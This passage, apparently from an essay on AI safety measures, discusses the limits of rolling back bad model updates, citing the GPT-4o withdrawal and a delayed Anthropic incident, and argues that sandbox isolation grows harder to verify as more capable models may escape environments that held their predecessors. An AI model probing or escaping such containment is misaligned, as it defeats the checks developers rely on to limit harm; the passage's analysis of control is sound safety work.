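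Rollback limits how long a bad policy stays in use. The expected harm is roughly the number of uses per hour, times the chance of harm per use, times the hours until someone withdraws the policy. OpenAI began withdrawing the GPT-4o update after three days, and Anthropic's earliest incident went unnoticed for three months. Restoring an earlier model removes what the new one learned, but it can't undo an attack on another company or advice that a user has already followed. Moldovan and Abbeel required that a system be able to return to its starting state, which for these systems would have to include everything the model has affected.

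Isolation also becomes harder to verify as models improve. A test environment that contained one model for a million runs may not contain a more capable successor, so the earlier runs are weak evidence about the new risk. Developers have to search for weaknesses again with each model, and the strongest available tester is often the model they are trying to contain.
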